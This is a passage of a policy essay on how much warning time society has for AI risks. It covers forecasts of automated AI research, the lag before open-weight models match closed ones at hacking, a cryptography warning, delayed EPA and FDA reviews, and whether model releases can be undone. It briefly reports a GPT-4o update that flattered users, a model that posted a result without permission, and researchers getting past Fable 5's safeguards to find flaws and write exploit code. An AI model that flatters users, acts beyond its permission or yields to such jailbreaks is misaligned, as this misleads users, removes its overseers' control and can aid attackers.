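Automated AI research matters more than any single hacking tool because it could shorten the warning time for every other danger. It is also much harder to forecast. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, publishes regular forecasts. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one author's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up.

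The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 considers a more demanding milestone, AI that can replace the best human AI researchers. All the authors now think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest gave only a 50% chance of it happening before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

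A month earlier, Epoch AI had published a finding that seems to point the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen the human method. They ran experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a study in which agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research projects. The researchers who had devised the projects rejected both results.

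These findings are consistent with the forecast, since AI can make researchers much faster well before it can replace them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But anyone can check the result of this task with a stopwatch, and models do best on such tasks. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is likewise an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Much of the disagreement is about whether faster engineering will soon lead to good original ideas, which neither METR's pilot nor Epoch's test can settle.

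A legislature that takes three years to pass a law cannot time it using a forecast that shifts by more than a year between updates. It could instead decide in advance what to do if a model reached a certain result on a test like Epoch's, say half of the human method's improvement. But such a test quickly becomes less informative. Two newer models did better on Epoch's, but the human method was already in their training data. Each new generation of models may need to be tested on a new discovery that is not in its training data.

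### From one developer to everyone

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". At first, only a few well-funded companies can build a model with a given ability. Computing then gets cheaper, other developers learn the techniques, and eventually someone publishes a model that anyone can download. Toner argues that governments could stop this spread only with very intrusive controls, and probably not for long, so they should expect it and use the buffer to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software.

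The usual way to measure the buffer is to compare scores. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, sets out the calculation:

gap = D − T,

where D is the release date of an open-weight model and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as well. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The gap on general benchmarks is smaller. Epoch AI estimated in May that it had averaged four months since January, and in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) Sebastian Raschka put it at about three.

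If one of these gaps holds for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, an equally capable model should become free to download on roughly these dates.

| Estimate of the gap | Length | A match for Astra is downloadable in |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, hacking, 2025 | 6–10 months | March to July 2027 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | March or April 2027 |
| AISI, hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months | January to April 2027 |
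| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | 4 months | January 2027 |
| Raschka, general ability, December 2026 | About 3 months | December 2026 |

The estimates for hacking are the better guide, because a model can catch up on general benchmarks and still be worse at hacking. But every estimate measures how long open-weight developers took to match an earlier ability, and they may need more or less time to match a sudden advance. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce the jumps of April 2026.

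The gap also depends on developers' decisions. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work. That delay lengthens the gap, while theft of a closed model's weights would shorten it.

Part of the buffer passes before defenders have good information. AISI published its Zero Energy results 89 days after OpenAI released the first model that could beat the range. If the gap is six to seven months, nearly half the buffer had passed by then, and if it is three months, almost all of it had. OpenAI had given an earlier warning in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, but a network manager learns less from a company's statement about its own product than from a government report on how the model broke in.

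Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a security newsletter from June, agrees that nobody can keep these abilities out of attackers' hands. A delay can still help. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Attackers who get a powerful model later will find fewer of those flaws, at least on systems whose owners have installed the updates.

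### From availability to harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the main reason to expect more time. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise production. Factors such as safety rules and liability further slow adoption in hospitals, banks and courts. If AI's large effects come only after such changes, society will have years to notice problems, even if the models improve every month.

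The argument is strong for harms that depend on institutions, such as a bank relying on AI for lending decisions or a government using it to allocate benefits. It is weaker once an institution has adopted AI. A company that already uses a model over the internet can switch to a more capable one in a day, so a slow first adoption is weak evidence that later changes will reach its customers slowly.

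Attackers can work outside institutions, so they can try a new tool without a procurement process or legal review and tolerate failures that would end a hospital's trial. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so he expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic because software makers can use the same tools to find flaws before attackers do. The record number of fixes in 2026 supports their view, but a fix protects people only after they install it.

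Sometimes a fix helps attackers. Developers of the web browser Firefox publish changes to its code before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn these published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Users in such cases have no warning time, because the attack is possible before the update arrives.

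Events in 2026 give a rough idea of the delay. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. By early November, experts had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in discovered flaws, as slow adoption would predict. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Both reports could be true, since attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. If the rise did begin in September, it came about five months after Mythos Preview first finished AISI's easy range, and officials took another two months or more to report it.

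The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness. They combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. This is partly reassuring, because ordinary precautions still work. But harm can rise before the most advanced abilities have spread, and attackers who buy from resellers can bypass the open-weight gap.

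### A warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods now protecting the internet. They told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or explain how the weaknesses work. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

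In this case the warning came before any known attack and the remedy already existed, but applying it takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. The NCSC's March 2025 timetable gives British organisations until 2028 to find what they must replace, until 2031 to replace the most important parts, and until 2035 to finish. Earlier migrations were slow too. In 2005, researchers announced a serious weakness in SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. A team demonstrated a practical attack in 2017, and the US standards agency has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for retiring SHA-1 completely.

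A rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca, written with quantum computers in mind, shows why the deadline may be earlier than it looks. Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, that moving to new cryptography takes y years, and that attackers will be able to break the old kind in z years. An organisation is too late if

x + y > z.

The time secrets must last, x, matters because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. If an organisation finishes replacing its vulnerable cryptography in 2035, nine years from now, and its secrets must last five years, it is safe only if attackers need at least 14 years to break the old encryption. Finishing by mid 2027 reduces the 14 years to about five and a half. This rule applies only if the weaknesses affect encryption. If they affect digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, the organisation only needs the replacement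 time, y, to be shorter than the time attackers need, z.

Nobody outside a small group knows z. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model could probably do so too, and it now knows there is something to find. If open-weight models matched the unreleased ones within six or seven months, many people could have the methods by June or July 2027. This may take longer, because estimates of the gap start from a closed model's release, and these models are not out yet. The time available might be enough for the two companies, but it is far too little for an organisation working to the 2035 timetable.

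### Would anyone recognise the alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that people would not agree that AGI was close until it was too late to prepare. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room while students completed a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. People look to others to decide whether there is an emergency, and everyone is trying to appear calm.

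Smoke is often better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, but people can leave when an alarm sounds without feeling foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky expected no such signal for AGI. He thought each new achievement would impress some people and look ordinary to others, and that experts who could not imagine how to build AGI would conclude that it was decades away.

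There were plenty of alarms in 2026, including a Five Eyes alert in June and the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December. Officials were evidently more willing to appear alarmed than Yudkowsky's argument would suggest, but people still disagreed about what the evidence meant. One newsletter concluded from the June alert that restricting access to powerful models was pointless, while the NCSC continued to stress that familiar precautions work. Two groups of specialists also published on automating AI research within five weeks of each other. One publication could lead a reader to expect automated researchers in 2027, and the other could suggest that models were barely able to begin the job. This disagreement fits Yudkowsky's prediction about AGI fairly well.

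It has held up less well for cryptography. The US National Security Agency responded to the newly found weaknesses by urging the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The agency could be that specific because cryptographers had spent years choosing replacements and governments had already told organisations to adopt them. No government has an equivalent instruction ready in case a laboratory announces that its AI can replace its best researchers.

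## Do institutions act when the evidence arrives?

Every policy of adjusting later depends on people doing what the evidence calls for, just as the new cryptography depends on someone installing it. AI rules are too new to show how often people do this. But American officials have been promising for decades to revise their decisions about public land, air pollution and new drugs, and researchers have followed up on many of these promises.

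### Flexible plans without the learning

US agencies that manage land, water and wildlife adopted Holling's adaptive management enthusiastically. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) examines how their plans fared when opponents sued. The agencies condensed Holling's cycle of modelling, monitoring and revision into the slogan "learning while doing". They often practised what Ruhl and Fischman call "a/m-lite", a diluted version closer to ad hoc contingency planning. Judges tended to like the theory but were frequently unimpressed by how agencies applied it. They also held that a promise to adjust later could not replace proof that a plan would meet the law's requirements.

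Lawsuits involve plans that somebody disliked, so these cases can't show what share of all promised revisions took place, and nobody seems to have counted. But the Interior Department admits in its own guide that adaptive management is "infrequently implemented", even though many plans call for it. Nie and Schultz (2011) quote this admission in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* and attribute the infrequent use partly to agencies' preference for discretion. In 2005 and 2008, for example, the US Forest Service argued that it needed to respond faster to new science. Its new planning rules made forest plans "strategic and aspirational" and dropped some of the firmest standards, including one that protected the viability of wildlife populations. These changes gave the agency more flexibility but made it much harder for outsiders to hold it to any commitment.

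Nie and Schultz's remedy is the trigger, an if-then commitment tied to monitoring results. A "yellow light" might slow drilling when a protected species begins to decline, and a "red light" would mark a legal limit. Agencies can choose whether to make these commitments enforceable. In the eight cases Nie and Schultz studied, some triggers led to detailed, legally binding actions, while others led only to a list of measures the agency might consider.

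The regulation of waterfowl hunting in the US is a rare success. In *Governing for Learning*, Johnson and Pine describe how officials have updated the hunting rules every year since 1995. Officials keep several competing models of the bird population, compare each model's predictions with the next count, and give more weight to the models that predicted well. They then use the updated weights to set the next year's rules. Because the rules have to be set every year anyway, officials can act on new evidence without anyone having to reopen a settled question. Managers later reconsidered even the programme's goal, after realising that hunters cared about more than the size of the harvest. They have been much less successful at linking the programme to habitat conservation, which other authorities control.

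### A deadline that needs a plaintiff

The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards by 1980 and every five years after that. GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the EPA had completed only one of six reviews by the first deadline. Two more took another four years, and the agency expected to finish the last three in 1989. The auditors blamed slow internal and external reviews, turnover among senior officials, and managers who waited for new studies. Each decision to wait for another study is reasonable, but repeated waiting can postpone a review indefinitely.

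Forty years later, the agency is still behind schedule. Each due date below is five years after the last review listed in Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's summary from April.

| Pollutant | Last review | Result | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | 2024 | Stricter limit | 2029 |
| Ozone | 2020 | No change | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2019 | No change | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2018 | No change | 2023 |
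| Lead | 2016 | No change | 2021 |
| Carbon monoxide | 2011 | No change | 2016 |

Five of the six reviews were overdue. For carbon monoxide, the agency has completed three reviews since 1971, although ten deadlines passed between 1980 and 2025. The evidence may support leaving a limit unchanged, but the agency can't know that without a review.

The problem extends beyond these six standards. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA's Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* found that 196 of 200 rules in three Clean Air Act programmes since 1993 were late, with an average delay of 2,072 days. The institute campaigns against much federal regulation, but government auditors found similar delays. According to GAO's *Clean Air Act*, the EPA completed its first eight-year review of a standard for toxic air pollutants in March 2005, and 19 such reviews were past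 due.

The Act allows citizens to sue the EPA when it misses a deadline, and for decades such suits got late reviews moving. Suits over late reviews have stopped under the current Trump administration. Jenner & Block expl
ains that environmental groups prefer an overdue review to one whose result they expect to dislike. The EPA has stopped defending the stricter particle limit of 2024 and has asked a court to cancel it. These groups still sue when they want the outcome, and in April 2026 several went to court to make the EPA identify the areas that fail to meet the particle limit.

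An agency can also meet a deadline by leaving some scientific advice for later. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* records that in 2020 the EPA's head insisted on finishing the ozone review that year. He acknowledged that many of the scientific advisers' "more substantial or cross-cutting" comments would therefore have to wait for the next review. By April 2026 the agency had not published a plan for that review.

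### Drugs on sale before the proof

American drug regulation has the closest equivalent to releasing an AI model and learning from its use. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious illnesses based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return, the company has to run a confirmatory trial. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the agency can withdraw the approval.

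Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, checked 177 of these trial requirements. Companies typically had three and a half years to finish a trial. Of the 100 trials that were complete or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Half of those had since finished, typically about a year late, but 24 were still incomplete. In the meantime, patients and insurers pay for unproven drugs. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* that public insurance programmes spent more than $18 billion in four years on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

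AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) summarises a study by Edward Cliff and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA. The study covered 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA gave accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. Trials showed that patients lived longer or better in 20 cases and failed to show it in 19. The other seven had no results after more than five years. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, more than the 20 with a shown benefit, and ten left the market.

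At least nine uses (29 − 20) therefore received regular approval without evidence of longer or better life. If all ten withdrawals came from the 19 uses that had failed to show a benefit, the system removed 53% of them. Releasing the illustrative product discussed earlier broke even when harm had a 21% chance of being both seen and acted on. If harm counts as seen only when a trial finishes on time, the drug figures give a chance of 0.46 × 0.53, or about 24%. This comparison is very rough, because the two numbers come from different groups of drugs and a late trial is still useful. But it suggests that a respected regulator with clear legal powers might only just exceed the 21% threshold.

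The FDA can reply that it did follow the evidence. It often accepts slower tumour growth as proof of benefit, and a trial can miss a gain in survival if patients in the comparison group later switch to the new drug. Older Americans also gained about 76,000 years of life from cancer drugs with accelerated approval between 2012 and 2022, according to an estimate in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). Three approvals produced 68% of that gain, and fewer than half the patients took a drug that extended survival. A scheme that corrects many of its mistakes late can still be worthwhile if its successes are large enough.

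### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress tightened the rules in December 2022, after a controversial Alzheimer's drug drew attention to the scheme. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants approval, and it can withdraw a drug through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of every year.

The first of these changes has probably had the clearest effect. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* found that ten of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials running or complete when approved. This should bring answers sooner. In FDA data on cancer drugs, reported in Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*, conversion to full approval took an average of three years when the trial was already running and 4.9 years when it started after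 accelerated approval. Companies may start trials earlier for their most promising drugs, though, so the early start may not explain the whole difference.

The reform's effect on withdrawals is harder to judge. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) identifies only three companies that have contested a withdrawal. The two cases before the reform took 11 and 30 months, and the one afterwards took seven. But the average time to withdraw a cancer drug fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024, and the FDA had begun withdrawing more of them before the reform became law. Public criticism and a more determined agency probably explain part of the change.

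### Why promises become harder to keep

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government may have good reason to break a promise that was sensible when it was made. For example, a government might announce that it will never build flood defences on a flood plain. If people believed this, nobody would build houses there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is better than letting them flood. Builders foresee this and build anyway. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best beforehand is no longer the best choice later.

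A threat to withdraw a drug has the same weakness. It gives the company a reason to run the trial, but by the time the results arrive, patients and doctors rely on the drug, which makes it harder to withdraw. Anthropic's promise to pause, which it dropped in 2026, also became harder to keep as rivals caught up.

The earlier rule for deciding whether to pause, p > C/L, also applies to withdrawing a product, where C is the cost of withdrawal and L is the loss from leaving a harmful product in use. If C is 10 and L is 100, withdrawal is justified once the probability that the product is harmful exceeds 10%. C rises as people come to depend on the product, but L usually rises too, because a harmful product does more damage when more people use it. If C rises to 60, the threshold rises to 60% if L is unchanged, but stays at 10% if L also grows sixfold. Wide use therefore raises the standard of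 proof only when C grows faster than L, or when officials notice the cost of withdrawal more than the harm.

Officials often notice the loss of a product more, because the people who would lose it know who they are. Elevidys, a gene therapy for children with a fatal muscle disease, missed the main goal of its confirmatory trial. The FDA gave it regular approval anyway for patients who could still walk, partly because families valued improvements on secondary measures. After several patients died of liver failure, the agency abruptly demanded that shipments stop. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment of children who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticise the FDA for departing from its normal procedure, which would have given families time to comment and prepare. The parents' position was understandable, since their children had few alternatives, but their influence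 shows how users can make a product hard to withdraw even when the evidence for it is poor.

With older industrial hazards, the delay could last for generations. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common kind of asbestos in 1999. Asbestos is one of 14 case histories in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), which also covers hazards such as benzene and overfishing. The agency chose cases in which the warnings had proved right, so they can't show how often warnings are right. Its second volume, in 2013, examined 88 supposed false alarms and found only four in which regulators had clearly acted without need. That is some evidence that early action is not usually mistaken, although it does not cover warnings that everyone ignored and forgot.

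### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, warns that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. It notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence partly to delay regulation. Companies often hold the best evidence themselves, so a government that waits for it relies on those with the most to lose from disclosing it. The paper therefore argues that the first AI laws should produce evidence, for instance through model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

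In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in Science, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors defend evidence-based policy. They too want governments to generate evidence, by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers from legal threats. The two papers agree about much of what to do first and differ mainly in emphasis. Casper's group is more worried that the demand for evidence will become an excuse not to act, while Bommasani's is more worried that governments will make policy before anyone knows enough to support it.

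Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, proposed a way to resolve this dispute in 2024, during the debate over SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed. It noted that an earlier paper by scholars on the "evidence-based" side had called for a blueprint matching possible findings to policy responses, which is close to an if-then commitment. Transformer argued that governments should require companies to write such commitments and keep them, but should not yet set the thresholds in law, because nobody knew enough to choose them well. It also warned that a law might come too late if legislators started work on it only after a model had crossed a threshold and then took 24 months.

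The record of drug regulation supports both groups' practical advice, since requiring trials to start before approval seems to produce evidence sooner. But at least nine of the 19 disappointing cancer treatments kept their approval after the results came in, which shows a gap in that advice. Rules that produce evidence also need a decision about what will follow from it, as in Transformer's proposal.

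### What carries over to AI

No study has compared these three fields directly, and they differ in money, law and subject, so any list of what made officials act is partly guesswork. Automatic defaults have perhaps the best record. FDA guidance from 2025, quoted by Clinical Leader (2026), says the agency "does not intend to grant Accelerated Approval" if a trial it requires to be underway isn't. The company can't sell the drug until it starts the trial, so it has a strong reason to start, and officials can hold it to its promise by doing nothing. A similar default would work for AI wherever a developer needs permission, and Utah's prescribing pilots already have one. Frontier developers mostly decide for themselves when to release a model, so a government would first have to create a power to refuse permission.

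Enforcement by outsiders is easier to copy. A legislature could let citizens or state officials sue when an AI regulator misses a review date, without first settling what the review should conclude. The air quality record suggests that such lawsuits would speed up reviews only while somebody hoped to gain from them. Voluntary promises by companies usually give outsiders no such right to sue. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) gives an example from biology. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should create gene-edited babies yet, but no binding rule prevented it. A Chinese researcher announced the first such births in 2018, and China criminalized the practice only afterwards.

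Binding triggers would help with AI if the people bound by them could not rewrite them when they were about to apply. This rigidity is also their main drawback, because it may leave a trigger relying on a measurement that is no longer very informative. One compromise is to let a company or agency replace a trigger only well before a model is likely to reach it, or only with an outside body's approval.

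The waterfowl programme will probably be the hardest to imitate. Johnson and Pine recommend adaptive management only where a decision recurs, the decision maker has enough control over the outcome, scientists can build plausible models of how the system will respond, and officials can change course afterwards. Renewing prescriptions in one state meets these conditions fairly easily, but overseeing frontier models does not, because each new model may behave differently from the last and no single authority controls all the companies and countries that build them.

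## Can a release, a dependence or a rule be undone?

Officials who act on the evidence still need to be able to reverse what was done. Reversibility is how far withdrawing a product or rule restores the earlier situation, and how much money and effort that takes. It varies widely in AI, because a company can switch off a model on its own computers in an evening, but nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded.

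In the worked example from earlier, release broke even when harm had about a 21% chance of being seen and acted on. That assumed that withdrawal would stop all 105 of the damage still to come. Suppose that it stops only a share c, while honest users obey and lose the benefits. If q is the chance that someone sees the harm and acts, the value of releasing the product is

−4 + q(21c − 2).

If withdrawal stops half the later damage, q has to be 0.47 for release to break even.

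### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Hosted models, which run on computers that the developer controls or rents, are the easiest to withdraw. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one such model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees and others living in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore disabled both models for everyone that evening but kept its older models available. According to Stan's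 *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

The government cited national security. Amazon's researchers had found how to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The administration had reportedly asked Anthropic to take Fable off the market voluntarily, and the company's chief executive had resisted.

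Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the technique, which found only a few minor, known flaws. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because nobody can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and grounded in technical facts.

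The alarm was probably false, or at least exaggerated. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its small, older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also concluded that the prompts supported defensive work (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)). Other observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the company had described its first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly.

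Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, complaining that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders", Cybersecurity Dive reported. The disruption also spread abroad. A British member of parliament says in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* that UK hospitals, companies and researchers were already using Fable, although it had been out for only three days.

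On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after it had disappeared. Anthropic had changed Fable by adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding.

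Even a justified order would have achieved less than it seemed to, because one of the models that reproduced the demonstration was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. No American order could remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Most customers had also had little time to become dependent on Fable. The US military had used Anthropic's models for longer. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which required the armed forces to stop using its models. In mid-June the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic switched off Fable in an evening, but a large organisation under direct orders may have been only two-thirds of the way through moving off Anthropic's models after three months.

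Limiting a model before its general release avoids much of this disruption. People waiting for the model may be annoyed, but they have not yet built anything on it. The US government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

### The model that users wanted back

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how attachment can make a withdrawal harder. On 25 April 2025 the company updated the model, then the default in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later, and the rollback took about a day. It later acknowledged that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the release, although its quantitative tests and a small user trial had looked good.

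The conditions for this reversal were nearly ideal. OpenAI had kept the old version, the fault was obvious to anyone who used the new one, and few people had grown fond of the new personality in only four days.

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT without notice. GPT-4o was 15 months old, and some users relied on it for companionship or emotional support. They protested so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users still objected. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, but given how many people use ChatGPT, that could mean hundreds of thousands of them.

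Their objections were fairly reasonable, since a company had removed something they valued and offered a substitute they liked less. But such objections are a problem for anyone who plans to release a model and withdraw it if it proves harmful, because the people most harmed by a model that encourages unhealthy attachment may be the ones who most strongly oppose its withdrawal.

### Copies that no switch reaches

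A developer can switch off a hosted model because every request passes through computers it controls. This control also lets it add a new classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable, or block a suspicious account. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, they can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the download page and issue a warning, but it cannot disable the copies or force their owners to install a fix. It can also change the licence for future users, but a licence only restrains people who obey it willingly or whom the developer can find and sue.

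In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of a language model called WizardLM-2, realised they had skipped a required test for toxic output, and took the weights down within about a day. By then other people had copies and were posting them elsewhere. Little harm seems to have come of it, but copies of a dangerous model would have spread in the same way.

Recalling a released model fails even if almost everyone cooperates. Suppose 1,000 people download a model and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them delete it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Anyone who keeps a copy can make more.

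Old copies become less important over time. Most people move on to better models, and a hacking tool loses some of its value as software makers repair the flaws it can find. This is less reassuring for biology, because protecting people against a disease is harder than updating software. In the example above, c should measure the share of harmful use that a recall stops, which could be close to zero even if nine users in ten obey.

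Nobody can remotely switch off an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, which protects its users when a government orders a shutdown over a false alarm. A British hospital running such a model on its own machines would not have lost it on 12 June, whatever the US government ordered. For the same reason, people misusing a downloaded model can keep running it even when a shutdown order is justified.

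Theft is worse than open release in that nobody has decided beforehand that the model is safe enough to share. The owner also may not know that a copy exists. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, to approved researchers. Within about a week somebody put them on a file-sharing network, and Meta's later requests to remove copies did not undo the leak. After a theft, switching off the official service would cut off its customers but leave the thief with a working model.

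A published method is harder still to withdraw, because people can remember it and write it out again. In the 1990s, American rules restricted exports of strong encryption software. Supporters of an encryption program called PGP printed its source code in books, sent the books abroad and scanned the pages back into computers. Anthropic and OpenAI have one reason to withhold their new cryptographic methods, which is that they can publish them later but could never take them back. The same problem arose on a small scale when OpenAI's model posted a result without permission and others reused it before the company could remove it.

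Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo damage that has already occurred. If a criminal has used it to steal and publish medical records, disabling it won't make the records private again.

### Steps that add up

A society could also lose the ability to go back without anyone making an irreversible decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen even if each AI system did what its owner asked. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

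AI could weaken it in several ways at once. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose customers to rivals that let AI decide faster. When people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to pay for training, so the skills can begin to disappear before AI can replace them. A government that taxes AI companies' profits instead of wages depends less on having educated and productive citizens, so it has less reason to give them schools or political rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which can buy the loyalty of their elites and need little from anyone else.

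Solving one of these problems can make another worse. A government that shares AI profits among people who have lost their wages may prevent poverty, but those people then depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call people's eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible". They think people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

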